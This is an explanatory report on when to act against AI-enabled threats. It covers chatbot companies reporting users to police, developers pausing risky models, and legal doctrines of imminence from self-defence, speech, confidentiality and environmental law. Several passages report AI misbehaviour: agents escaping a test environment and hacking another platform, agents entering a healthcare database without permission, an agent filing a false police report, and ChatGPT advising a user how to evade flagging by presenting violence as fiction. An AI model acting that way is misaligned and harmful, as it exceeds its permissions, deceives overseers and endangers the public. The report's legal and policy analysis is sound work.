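# How Early to Act on AI-Enabled Threats: Imminence, Time Windows and Risk Thresholds

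## The question and the terms it uses

Governments, companies and individuals sometimes see signs that artificial intelligence may cause serious harm, or that someone may use it to cause harm, well before anything has happened. They then have to choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting for more. The problem is older than AI. Self-defence law limits when a person may strike first, medical confidentiality rules cover when a therapist may warn a patient's intended victim, and environmental law deals with damage that may take decades to appear. AI creates new cases of the problem, because a chatbot company can read a user's plans in the user's own words, and a developer can find a dangerous ability in a model before anyone has used it. In this report, an intervention is any step that someone takes to prevent a harm, from closer monitoring to an armed attack.

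### Three cases

Suppose that over several evenings a chatbot user describes a shooting but never names a date. The company that runs the chatbot is the first to see this, and perhaps the only one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles such chats in ChatGPT. Automated systems flag them, trained staff read them in context, and OpenAI may close the account. It calls the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

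Reporting a user to the police can seriously harm that user. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, reported a Florida woman who had written that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. Officers arrested her on a felony charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*; she says the conversation was a diary. Anthropic also reported a San Francisco user for threatening its chief executive, but that user was neither arrested nor charged. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a farmer in Brazil who spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI reported his messages about killing his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only the farmer's half of the chat. Not reporting a user may put other people at risk. *When Is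 Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Florida arrest alongside the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where a person killed eight people. OpenAI had closed that person's account eight months earlier without telling the police.

In the next case, a developer tests its next frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), and the results suggest that the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, but there is no particular suspect. The developer can test further, tighten security, filter out dangerous requests or hold the model back. Outside evaluators can warn, and a government can order a halt. OpenAI faced a similar situation in August 2026, with hacking rather than biology as the concern. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)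 that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in a model called Astra. The company expanded its safety testing, slowed development and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

This sort of caution delays a developer's releases and reduces its sales. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 of "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". The company had held back new models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that spot dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. Customers can also lose access to models if a government steps in. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut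 off foreign nationals from its two newest models, reportedly after Amazon and other companies had warned that users could get round the safeguards. Anthropic complied by blocking everybody, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Apart from a group of trusted US organisations, customers had gone without the models for almost three weeks.

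In the last case a state learns that a rival may finish a dangerous AI system in two years. It could share its evidence with allies, propose a treaty with inspections, stop the sale of advanced chips to the rival, sabotage the project or bomb it. Chip makers and their customers would bear much of the cost of an export ban. An air strike would kill people in the rival state and might start a war. If the state does nothing, the finished system could harm people, who may live in neither country. The state could also slow its own AI projects and hope that the rival follows. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that opponents of an AI slowdown in the United States argue that restrictions could let China get ahead.

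### The ladder of interventions

The possible steps in all three cases form a rough ladder, from mild to severe.

| Step | Chatbot user | Developer's model | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Software flags the chats and staff read them | The developer runs more tests, or lets outsiders run them | Intelligence services watch the project |
| Warn | The company alerts a parent or a trusted contact | The developer publishes the test result | The state tells allies, or the rival, what it knows |
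| Restrict | The company closes the account | The developer filters requests or delays release | The state bans chip exports to the rival |
| Report | The company tells the police | The developer tells a government agency | The state takes its evidence to an international body |
| Order | A court bars the user from owning guns | A government makes the developer withdraw the model | The UN Security Council demands a halt |
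| Use force | Police detain the user | Officials seize the computers that hold the model | The state sabotages or bombs the project |

A company can usually decide on its own to monitor, warn, restrict and report, but only governments can issue binding orders or, except in self-defence, lawfully use force. Cheon and colleagues divide the path of a reported chat into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral, and later use by prosecutors and courts. The company makes the decisions up to the referral, and the government makes them afterwards. The chat may then be used to punish someone for what he wrote rather than to prevent a shooting, and Cheon and colleagues argue that this use needs its own justification. A report may also lead to an arrest that the company did not intend.

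A step's place on the ladder is a poor guide to the total burden it imposes. Monitoring burdens each person only slightly but affects every user of the chatbot, while an arrest affects one person. The Commerce Department's order concerned foreign nationals, but it cut off nearly everyone's access to two models.

Some precautions don't require a warning sign. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic is holding back releases and has moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay a proactive step, not a reaction to a safety or security risk. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on later ones.

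### False alarms and misses

People who must decide whether to intervene can make two kinds of error. They can intervene when no harm was coming (a false alarm) or fail to intervene when it was (a miss).

With the chatbot user, a false alarm sends police to somebody who was venting or writing fiction, and a miss can leave people dead. OpenAI has said that it weighs users' privacy and the distress of needless police contact against the possibility of violence, as Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* reports. For the developer, a false alarm delays the model by months and loses whatever good it would have done in that time, while a miss could lead to an epidemic. For the state, a false alarm could lead to a war over a system that would never have worked.

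A company that reports users on weaker signs will miss fewer attackers but send police to more harmless people, and a stricter threshold does the reverse. Gathering better evidence can reduce both errors, but it often takes time, and the harm may come first.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. If police arrest a man and no shooting follows, the arrest may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but Rijo points out that it did not say how many led to charges or how many conversations it had drawn them from. Outsiders cannot tell from that figure what share were false alarms.

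Warnings about models are easier to check. OpenAI evaluated Astra further and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. The August warning was therefore right about what the model could do. Tests of the model cannot show whether anybody would have used it to do harm.

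### Warning, response and harm on one timeline

The threat horizon is the time between now and the expected moment of harm. Response time is how long a given intervention needs to take effect. A trigger is a condition that permits or requires an intervention once it is met.

Suppose the rival state's system will be ready in 24 months and could do harm from that day. Suppose also that a ban on chip exports would take 18 months to stop the project.

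```
month 0     month 6                             month 24
today       last useful start                   harm expected
|-----------|-----------------------------------|
            |<--------- response time --------->|
|<--------------- threat horizon -------------->|
```

The ban has to begin by month 6. If the state's trigger is met only at month 18, the ban is useless and the state must find a faster measure. Several of the faster measures, including sabotage and bombing, are among the most severe. A late trigger can therefore lead to a harsher intervention than an early one would have.

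Other delays use up part of the first six months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could lead to civilisational catastrophe, divides an intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. These activities can overlap, and an automatic limit can take effect before any human understands the fault. But if a safeguard depends on someone recognising the danger, slow or unreliable detection can make it fail when it would otherwise have worked. Stopping the source late may also prevent only further damage, without undoing harm that has already spread.

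Actual response times vary widely. The Florida woman sent her first reported message on 26 September and was charged with a felony on 30 September. Anthropic allowed itself six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft.

The threat horizon is rarely as clear as in the diagram. For the chatbot user, it could be one night, or no harm may be coming at all. The developer partly controls its own horizon. Few people can misuse a model before its release, so each week of delay tends to push the harm back by a week, unless somebody steals the model first. The state's two years are an estimate of when the rival will finish its system, and the harm may come later, or never, depending on what the rival does with it.

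A short horizon is also only one part of urgency. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) bases urgency on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads, and how much time remains for effective intervention. It rates the harm's reach, duration and reversibility separately. Under this scheme, a widespread harm that builds up slowly and leaves a long time to intervene calls for monitoring and early adjustment, while one that is urgent and hard to reverse calls for tests before deployment and a means of intervening afterwards.

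AI research uses the phrase "time horizon" in an unrelated sense. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it for the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. An AI with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds on half its attempts at work that takes an expert ten hours. This measure does not show when a harm will occur, and "threat horizon" never has this meaning.

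### Four candidate triggers

An imminence trigger permits intervention only when the danger is close or pressing, and the exact meaning of those words varies between fields of law. A fixed window counts only harms expected within a stated period, such as six months. An expected-harm test weighs the probability and size of a harm against the burden of preventing it, so an unlikely catastrophe can count for more than a probable minor harm. A capability trigger requires action once an AI system has a specified dangerous capability, whether or not anyone plans to use it.

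AI companies already use more than one of these standards. OpenAI calls the police about a person when the risk is imminent and credible, but it tightened its controls on Astra because of what the model might be able to do, without having identified an attacker. This difference is defensible because a false alarm about a person can put someone innocent in jail, while one about a model mostly wastes the developer's time and money.

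Risk thresholds for AI models are mostly based on capabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that existing definitions of intolerable AI risk are largely qualitative, capability-based or both. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for human misuse should instead be based on expected harm, with an estimate of how much more harm people would do with the AI than without it.

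A rule can also combine these ideas. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) would justify raising an alarm before any harm occurs if little time remains to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is very likely without action, and no single actor can see both the danger and the damage it would do.

The choice of trigger matters most in the case of the rival state. A project two years from completion falls outside a six-month window, and few people would call it imminent. It may meet an expected-harm test, depending on how likely the state considering the export ban thinks the rival is to succeed and then do harm. A capability trigger would apply only once the finished system could do the dangerous thing, 18 months after the last useful day to start the ban.

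## What "imminent" means in law

OpenAI calls the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk. Judges have argued for more than a century over what "imminent" means, and they use it in two senses. In the near-harm sense, the injury is about to happen, as when a man raises a knife. In the present-danger sense, the source of the injury exists now but the injury may come much later, as when solvent has leaked into a town's well and the first cancers will take 15 years to appear.

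The rival state's project is not imminent in the near-harm sense. Whether it is a present danger depends on whether an unfinished system counts as a danger. Judges rarely say which sense they mean, and the usual one varies by field of law.

### Self-defence

On 12 June 1985 Judy Norman shot her husband in the back of the head while he slept. He had abused her for about twenty years, put cigarettes out on her skin, forced her into prostitution and often threatened to kill her. The evening before, she had told sheriff's deputies that he had been beating her all day. They said they needed a warrant, and she said he would kill her if she had him arrested. On the day of the shooting she told him she would have him committed for treatment, and he answered that he would cut her throat before anyone reached him. A North Carolina jury convicted her of voluntary manslaughter, and the judge sentenced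 her to six years in prison.

Judy Norman shot her husband after walking to her mother's house to fetch the pistol. He had been asleep for some time, and nobody was attacking her when she fired. An appeal court ordered a new trial at which the jury could consider self-defence, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision. In *State of North Carolina v. Judy Ann Laws Norman*, Justice Mitchell (1989) used a law dictionary's definition of imminent danger as danger that "must be instantly met" and that calling for help cannot avert. A psychologist testified that Norman believed her death was inevitable, but Mitchell held that believing something inevitable "at some indefinite point in the future" is different from believing it imminent.

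He justified this strict version of the near-harm sense on the grounds that the law lets people kill only as a last resort, and that the court must be able to determine reliably that a deadly attack would otherwise have come. Without the requirement, he wrote, "opportune homicide" would become lawful based on a wife's own predictions. He also noted that, on the evidence, the husband had never inflicted an injury that came close to threatening her life.

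Justice Martin dissented, writing that imminence is "not bounded merely by measurable time". He argued that for someone with no escape and no moment of safety, the next attack is always imminent and could be fatal. Martin also cited the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have copied in part. Under the Code, a person may use force when she believes it "immediately necessary" to protect herself against unlawful force "on the present occasion". According to the official comment, which Martin quoted, she need not expect the attack at once.

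The Code's test therefore depends on when the defence is necessary, rather than when the attack will happen. Suppose an attacker has locked the front door and gone upstairs to load a gun. The shot may be ten minutes away, but now may be the victim's only chance to stop it, and the Code lets her act. Norman's case is harder even under the Code, since an attack the next morning may not be part of the same "occasion" as the previous evening's abuse.

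In 1996, a defendant asked North Carolina's court to overrule the Norman decision. Justice Webb answered in a few lines in *State v. Grant* that the court saw no reason to do so. Maryland's highest court took a broader view of imminence in 2017, on facts that look worse for the defendant. Karla Porter had hired a man to kill her abusive husband, and according to *Clear and Present Danger* (2017), a post on a Maryland appellate law blog, the main issue on appeal was what counts as an imminent threat to a battered spouse. The majority held that a threat need not be close in time to the killing to be imminent, and that a jury should have been able to consider imperfect self-defence, which reduces murder to manslaughter.

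### Speech

The US Supreme Court uses the near-harm sense when deciding whether a state may punish someone for urging others to break the law. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a rally in Ohio that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people, and he announced a march on Congress for the Fourth of July. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker aims at "imminent lawless action" and is likely to bring it about.

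The Court applied this test strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). After sheriff's officers cleared a street during an anti-war demonstration at Indiana University, Gregory Hess said loudly that the crowd would take it "later" or "again" (accounts differ). He may well have meant that afternoon. The Court held that his words were at worst a call for illegal action "at some indefinite future time" and reversed his disorderly conduct conviction.

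Justice Louis Brandeis had supplied much of the reasoning in 1927, in *Whitney v. California*. He wrote that danger can justify suppressing speech only if it is "so imminent that it may befall before there is opportunity for full discussion". He compared how soon the harm could occur with how long the mildest remedy, answering bad arguments with better ones, would take, rather than setting a limit in days or hours.

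Threats fall under a separate rule. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003) the Court defined a true threat as a serious expression of an intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group, and it set no limit on when the violence would have to come. A chatbot user who writes that he will shoot his colleagues next spring is not urging anyone else to act, so *Brandenburg* does not protect him, and the distant date does not protect him either. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), however, prosecutors must show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take his words as a threat. That is hard to show if he thought only a machine would read them.

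### Confidentiality

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. The police held him briefly, thought him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

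In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if he finds, or by the standards of his profession should find, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The duty depends on how serious the danger is and has no time limit. Poddar, the patient in the case, threatened to kill the victim when she returned from a trip, and he killed her about two months later. Some legislatures later added a time condition to their own versions of the duty. Colorado's 1986 statute, for instance, limited it to serious threats of imminent physical violence.

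Canada's courts kept the word "imminent" but broadened its meaning. "Jones", a pseudonym, was awaiting trial for an attack on a prostitute in Vancouver when his lawyer sent him to a psychiatrist, "Dr. Smith", to help prepare the defence. Renke's *Secrets and Lives* recounts that on 30 July 1997, in a ninety-minute interview, Jones told Smith he planned to kill a prostitute as a "trial run" and then kill others. He had prepared his basement for the first killing and arranged his holiday around it. Smith told the defence lawyer the next day that without treatment Jones was more likely than not to act on his fantasies. In November Smith learned that the sentencing judge would not be told this, and he asked a court for permission to disclose it.

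The case reached the Supreme Court of Canada as *Jones v. Smith* (1999), which lawyers usually cite as *Smith v. Jones*. All nine judges agreed that lawyer-client privilege had to yield, though three of them would have let Smith disclose only his own opinion, not what Jones had told him. The exception to privilege applies when there is an imminent risk of death or serious bodily harm to an identifiable person or group. The prostitutes of one Vancouver neighbourhood counted as an identifiable group. Judges must weigh the clarity, seriousness and imminence of the risk, and may give each factor a different weight from case to case.

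Justice Peter Cory, writing for the majority, illustrated imminence with a prisoner who vows to kill someone when he gets out in three years. Cory wrote that the threat can count as imminent if it is so intense and detailed that a reasonable bystander would be convinced he would carry it out. He required a "sense of urgency", which could concern some time in the future.

On this reading, whether harm is "imminent" depends mostly on how convinced a reader is that it will come, and little on when. The facts of Jones's case show why the Canadian judges needed this flexibility. He had been on bail since December 1996 and kept visiting the neighbourhood although his bail conditions forbade it, but nobody had charged him with another offence or, apparently, suspected him of one. As far as Smith knew, an attack had never been minutes away, but Jones had a plan, a prepared basement and a previous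 attempt.

Renke, a law professor at the University of Alberta, thought the decision correct in principle but complained that the Court had left professionals with a rough outline and little practical guidance. His complaint is fair, because if great seriousness can make up for weak imminence, a psychiatrist cannot tell in advance how imminent a threat must be. A reviewer at OpenAI who reads a graphic description of a shooting that gives no date would have the same problem. The threat might be imminent under Cory's test but would not be under Mitchell's.

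### Environmental law

The present-danger sense of "imminent" is well settled in US hazardous waste law. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act allows private parties to sue anyone whose waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), KFC had removed oil from the soil of a site it owned, on the county's orders, and sued the previous owners three years later to recover the $211,000 cost. The Supreme Court ruled against KFC because an imminent endangerment requires "a threat which is present now", even if people will feel its effects only later, and KFC had already removed the threat.

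A federal appeals court considered the second half of that formula in *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), a case about mercury that a chemical plant had released into Maine's Penobscot River. If a carcinogen released today may cause cancer in twenty years, the judges reasoned, the threat is near even though the harm is not. They upheld an order requiring the company to pay for a scientific study of the river. An uncertain and distant harm was enough to justify the order because a study is a mild step.

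A finished AI model that could help somebody make a biological weapon is more like the mercury than like a raised knife. It sits on the developer's servers and could do harm, perhaps years from now, if the developer releases it or a thief copies it. The comparison is imperfect because mercury does damage without anyone's help, while the model needs a person who wants to misuse it (or has to act harmfully by itself). Still, a present-danger rule would clearly apply to the finished model sooner than a near-harm rule would.

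### Lawsuits over future harm

Federal courts in the United States hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires, among other things, an injury that is "actual or imminent". In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs would be injured only if the government targeted their foreign contacts, relied on this law rather than its other powers, got a special court's approval, succeeded in the interception, and caught the plaintiffs' own conversations. Some plaintiffs had spent money on precautions, but the majority held that this could not create standing when the harm they feared was hypothetical.

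A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous Court let an anti-abortion group challenge an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns. The group had already faced one complaint under the law and planned to make similar statements again. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a future injury suffices if it is "certainly impending" or if there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur. A risk can be substantial even if the harm is far off. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five justices had let Massachusetts sue over greenhouse gases partly because it expected to lose coastal land by 2100. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that a century-long horizon made the imminence requirement "utterly toothless".

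A plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely without it, not merely possible. The Supreme Court applied this standard in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), where environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's sonar training off Southern California, which they said harmed whales. The Navy had trained there for forty years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal, and the Court lifted the disputed limits. A plaintiff must also show that she will probably win, that the balance of hardships favours her and that the order serves the public interest. Because the order protects her only until the court decides the case, the harm must be likely to occur before then.

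### The suit of 12 November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, cites executives' warnings of "imminent and catastrophic risks to humanity".

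*Clapper* does not govern this case. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* confirms that the plaintiffs filed in San Francisco Superior Court, and federal standing rules do not bind state courts. Their claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law. Under that law's own standing rule, a private plaintiff must have suffered an "injury in fact" and lost money or property as a result of the challenged practice.

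The state's supreme court explained this rule in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), a dispute between a doctors' association and a health insurer. Justice Evans wrote that voters who tightened the law in 2004 borrowed "injury in fact" from federal law, including the requirement that the injury be actual or imminent. They did not borrow the federal requirements that the injury be traceable to the defendant and that a court order be likely to remedy it, though California has its own test of causation. The association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. The court held that diverting staff time in this way can count as lost money or property if the organisation was pursuing a genuine mission it already had and the costs were separate from those of the lawsuit.

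The nonprofits do not need to show that a catastrophe is imminent to satisfy that rule. They say they have already diverted resources from other planned work to address the threat from the companies' models (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Each will have to prove that the spending served a mission it already had. This looks easy for the Alliance for Secure AI. It may be harder for Heat Initiative, which has spent years fighting for protections for children, although it says uncontrollable AI would make those protections worthless.

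The companies would prefer federal standing rules. Since *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), an organisation can no longer sue in federal court just because it has spent money on research and advocacy against the defendant's conduct, and the nonprofits' fear of catastrophe would face the same objection as the five-step chain in *Clapper*. But the companies may not be able to move the case to federal court. The claim is a state-law one and several defendants are based in California, which rules out the most common way to do so. A federal court that found no standing would also have to send the case back to San Francisco instead of dismissing it.

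Imminence matters again when the judge decides whether to grant an injunction. The statute allows one against anyone who engages, has engaged or proposes to engage in unfair competition. For an injunction before trial, California judges weigh the plaintiffs' chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. This test is more flexible than *Winter* because a strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on the other.

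Much of the harm that the plaintiffs describe has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the hundreds of OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July and hacked another company's platform. It then describes AI agents entering an Australian government healthcare database without permission and one sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents support the claims that Athrappully lists, including creating a public nuisance and failing to protect computer systems from unauthorised access.

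The order that the plaintiffs want would not affect the models that did these things. Each company could keep running its best current system, and the order would stop only more capable successors. The judge will therefore need a reason to infer the harm that the order would prevent from the different harm that the plaintiffs can document. The plaintiffs argue that the danger will grow with every increase in capability because the companies have no reliable method of control. This argument treats the companies' training programmes as a present danger, like the contaminated soil.

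The plaintiffs' argument has a weakness that the mercury case did not, because the more capable models do not yet exist. The companies can argue that each new model will get its own tests and safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that, after Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable ones. OpenAI can cite that pause in its defense, but the plaintiffs can reply that it could end on any day because it is voluntary.

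The plaintiffs also rely on what the executives have said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25%. This is poor evidence of near harm because he named no date, but much better evidence of a substantial risk, particularly from the head of a defendant company. A 25% chance would probably fall short of "likely" under *Winter*, if "likely" means more probable than not, but a California judge could weigh the size of the harm against its probability.

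### The argument for an imminence rule

Judges and philosophers who defend an imminence requirement usually rely on an argument of this shape:

1. A person may take a severe step against another only if a grave harm is nearly certain and nothing milder will prevent it.
2. A near harm is more certain than a distant one.
3. While a harm is still distant, milder means remain available.
4. People who act on their own predictions of distant harm will abuse the permission.
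5. So nobody should take a severe step until the harm is imminent in the near-harm sense.

Mitchell's opinion in the Norman case contains all these steps. The first premise is widely accepted, though a test that weighs probability against severity would loosen it for very large harms. Most of the disputes are about the other three.

### Nearness and certainty

A near harm tends to be more certain because it usually has fewer steps left before it occurs. The five-step chain in *Clapper* illustrates this. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the one before it had happened, the chance of harm at the start would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. After three of the steps had happened, it would be 64%.

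But the probability of harm depends mainly on the steps a person has completed. Jones had prepared a basement and planned how to dispose of a body, so he had completed many steps of a murder that might have been months away. A drunk man who types to a chatbot that he will kill his brother tonight has completed almost none. The time he names is some evidence, because it makes the plan more specific, but the short interval itself adds little.

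The premise offers even less support in the case of the developer's model. For an attack to happen, somebody would still have to gain access to the model, want to build a weapon, succeed with the model's help and use the weapon. The developer could find out how much help the model gives by running further tests for a few weeks. It would learn almost nothing more about the model by waiting until an attack was near, and it might never learn that an attack was near.

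A defender of the rule can argue that juries and police officers estimate probabilities badly but can see whether a threat is near, though this helps only when there is an event to observe. A jury could easily establish that Norman's husband was asleep, but a reviewer reading a plan without a date would find the date as hard to guess as the likelihood. Courts also consider likelihood directly. *Winter* requires it, and *Brandenburg* treats it as a condition separate from imminence, which would be pointless if nearness were good enough evidence of likelihood.

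### Time for milder means

Mitchell thought that Norman had "ample time and opportunity" to use other means. The record shows that she had spoken to the deputies and to a therapist, and had visited a mental health centre to discuss charges and possible commitment. When she went to the social services office, her husband followed her there and made her leave. Martin's dissent relies on this history. Time is useful only if a milder measure exists and would work, and the majority mostly assumed that one would.

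The legal scholar Paul Robinson made the same objection with a hypothetical kidnapping. A kidnapper announces that he will kill his prisoner in a week, and each morning he brings food, which gives the prisoner a chance to kill him and escape. Under a strict near-harm rule, the prisoner would have to wait until the kidnapper came to kill him, when he might have no chance. Richard Rosen, another legal scholar, concluded in *On Self-Defense, Imminence, and Women Who Kill Their Batterers* (1993) that imminence is only a way of expressing necessity, and that courts should follow necessity when the two conflict.

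In the three AI cases, the premise holds for some interventions but not others. If the rival's system is two years away, the state has time for talks and export controls, which is a good reason not to bomb the project this year. But that time doesn't justify delaying the export controls, because they take most of those two years to work.

When a chatbot company takes a mild measure such as closing an account, it stops receiving the user's messages there, including any that would have shown an attack to be near. Under a rule of reporting only threats that looked imminent, OpenAI would have had to recognise imminence from messages it no longer received after it closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. Imminence works better as a limit on severe steps, such as an arrest, than as a condition for telling someone who can look into the matter.

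### Limiting abuse

People who want to act are poor judges of whether they need to. A woman who kills her husband may want revenge or an inheritance, and a state may dislike its rival for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Requiring the danger to be near gives outsiders a fact to check. Mitchell feared that without this requirement "homicidal self-help" would become a lawful and even an easy solution to abuse. The same worry has shaped the law on when states may strike first, where states are strongly tempted to claim that a distant threat makes force necessary.

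The protection the rule gives depends on how strictly judges take "imminent" to mean that the harm is near. If a vow to kill in three years can count as imminent, as it can in Canada, anyone who describes a threat vividly enough can call it imminent. The nonprofits' press release uses the word for a danger with no date.

Procedure can partly replace a strict imminence rule. Smith asked a judge whether he could break Jones's confidence. The judge heard both sides, and the Supreme Court limited what Smith could disclose to the passages that bore on the danger. Norman asked nobody before she fired, and her act was irreversible. A strict imminence rule is most needed where one party decides alone and nobody can undo the result, as with a shooting or a secret air strike. It is less needed for a court order against a developer, because a judge has heard the developer's case and can lift the order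 later.

Companies that report users to the police fall between these two. No judge reviews the referral beforehand, so a strict trigger has some value as a check on careless or excessive reporting. But the police, prosecutors and courts can each decline to take the matter further. This gives limited protection to someone who waits in jail for their decisions, as the Brazilian farmer did.

### Ferzan's defence

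The replies so far treat imminence as a proxy for some other factor and suggest assessing that factor directly. Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, a philosopher of criminal law, rejects this view in *Defending Imminence* (2004). She argues that self-defence is a response to aggression, and that someone who has only thought about an attack, or will probably launch one some day, has not yet done anything that warrants force. The imminent attack is the act that makes him an aggressor. If she is right, even a perfect prediction would not justify killing a man before he had begun to attack, because he could still change his mind.

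Robinson's prisoner is a hard case for this view but perhaps does not refute it. The kidnapper is already committing an aggression by holding him, so the prisoner is arguably responding to that. Similar reasoning might apply to Norman, whom Martin described as a hostage to her husband's abuse for two decades. Ferzan's principle helps the defence if years of beatings and threats form one continuing aggression, and the prosecution if they form a series of separate ones, but it does not settle which they are.

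Her argument also concerns defensive force, which most of the interventions in the AI cases do not involve. A court ordered a study of mercury in a river without having to find an aggressor, and a developer that holds back its own model attacks no one. The argument is strongest against a state that is considering bombing its rival's laboratory, since building a dangerous system is not yet using it. A chatbot user who has only described a shooting has not attacked anyone either. On Ferzan's account the police may not shoot him for what he wrote, but that is no reason for the company not to warn his family.

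## Reporting chatbot users to the police

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account over what she had written about violence, but had not told the police. Lawyers and politicians in Canada and the United States have argued ever since over whether the company should have called the police.

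### From the flag to the shooting

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, staff considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but made no referral because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the killer's name became public, OpenAI found a second account she had used, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed, and gave it to the police.

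Other allegations have not yet been tested in court. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the first account thought the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Lawyers for the victims' families allege that the company kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*. They also claim that OpenAI gives suspended users tips on getting round the 30-day suspension.

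The US magazine Mother Jones published extracts from the chats in September, which Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* summarises. According to the magazine, OpenAI closed the user's first account because she had discussed attacking a real shopping mall. ChatGPT also described how deadly a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom and, on her second account, advised her that she could avoid being flagged by presenting violent scenes as fiction.

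If the magazine is right about the mall, the June chats named a target, though not the one she attacked. Police acting on them would have identified her but expected an attack in the wrong place. OpenAI stresses how little the chats revealed. Its lawyers told the court that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The province and the school district put the full history at more than 29,000 messages, a count that may include ChatGPT's replies.

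### What OpenAI now means by "imminent"

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. The company had worked with mental health, behavioural and police experts to revise its criteria "several months" before the letter, and so before the shooting. The revised criteria recognise that a user may be about to commit an attack without ever discussing its "target, means, and timing". The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Later that month OpenAI published the same flexible criteria and kept the test of an "imminent and credible" risk.

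Loosening a reporting threshold doesn't affect cases a company has already assessed unless the company reviews them again. OpenAI had the new criteria for part of the eight months before the attack, and the June account would have met them. O'Leary did not mention any re-examination of accounts closed under the old criteria. Solomon's office said that OpenAI had begun reviewing past cases by September, and that it was too soon to say whether the company had done enough.

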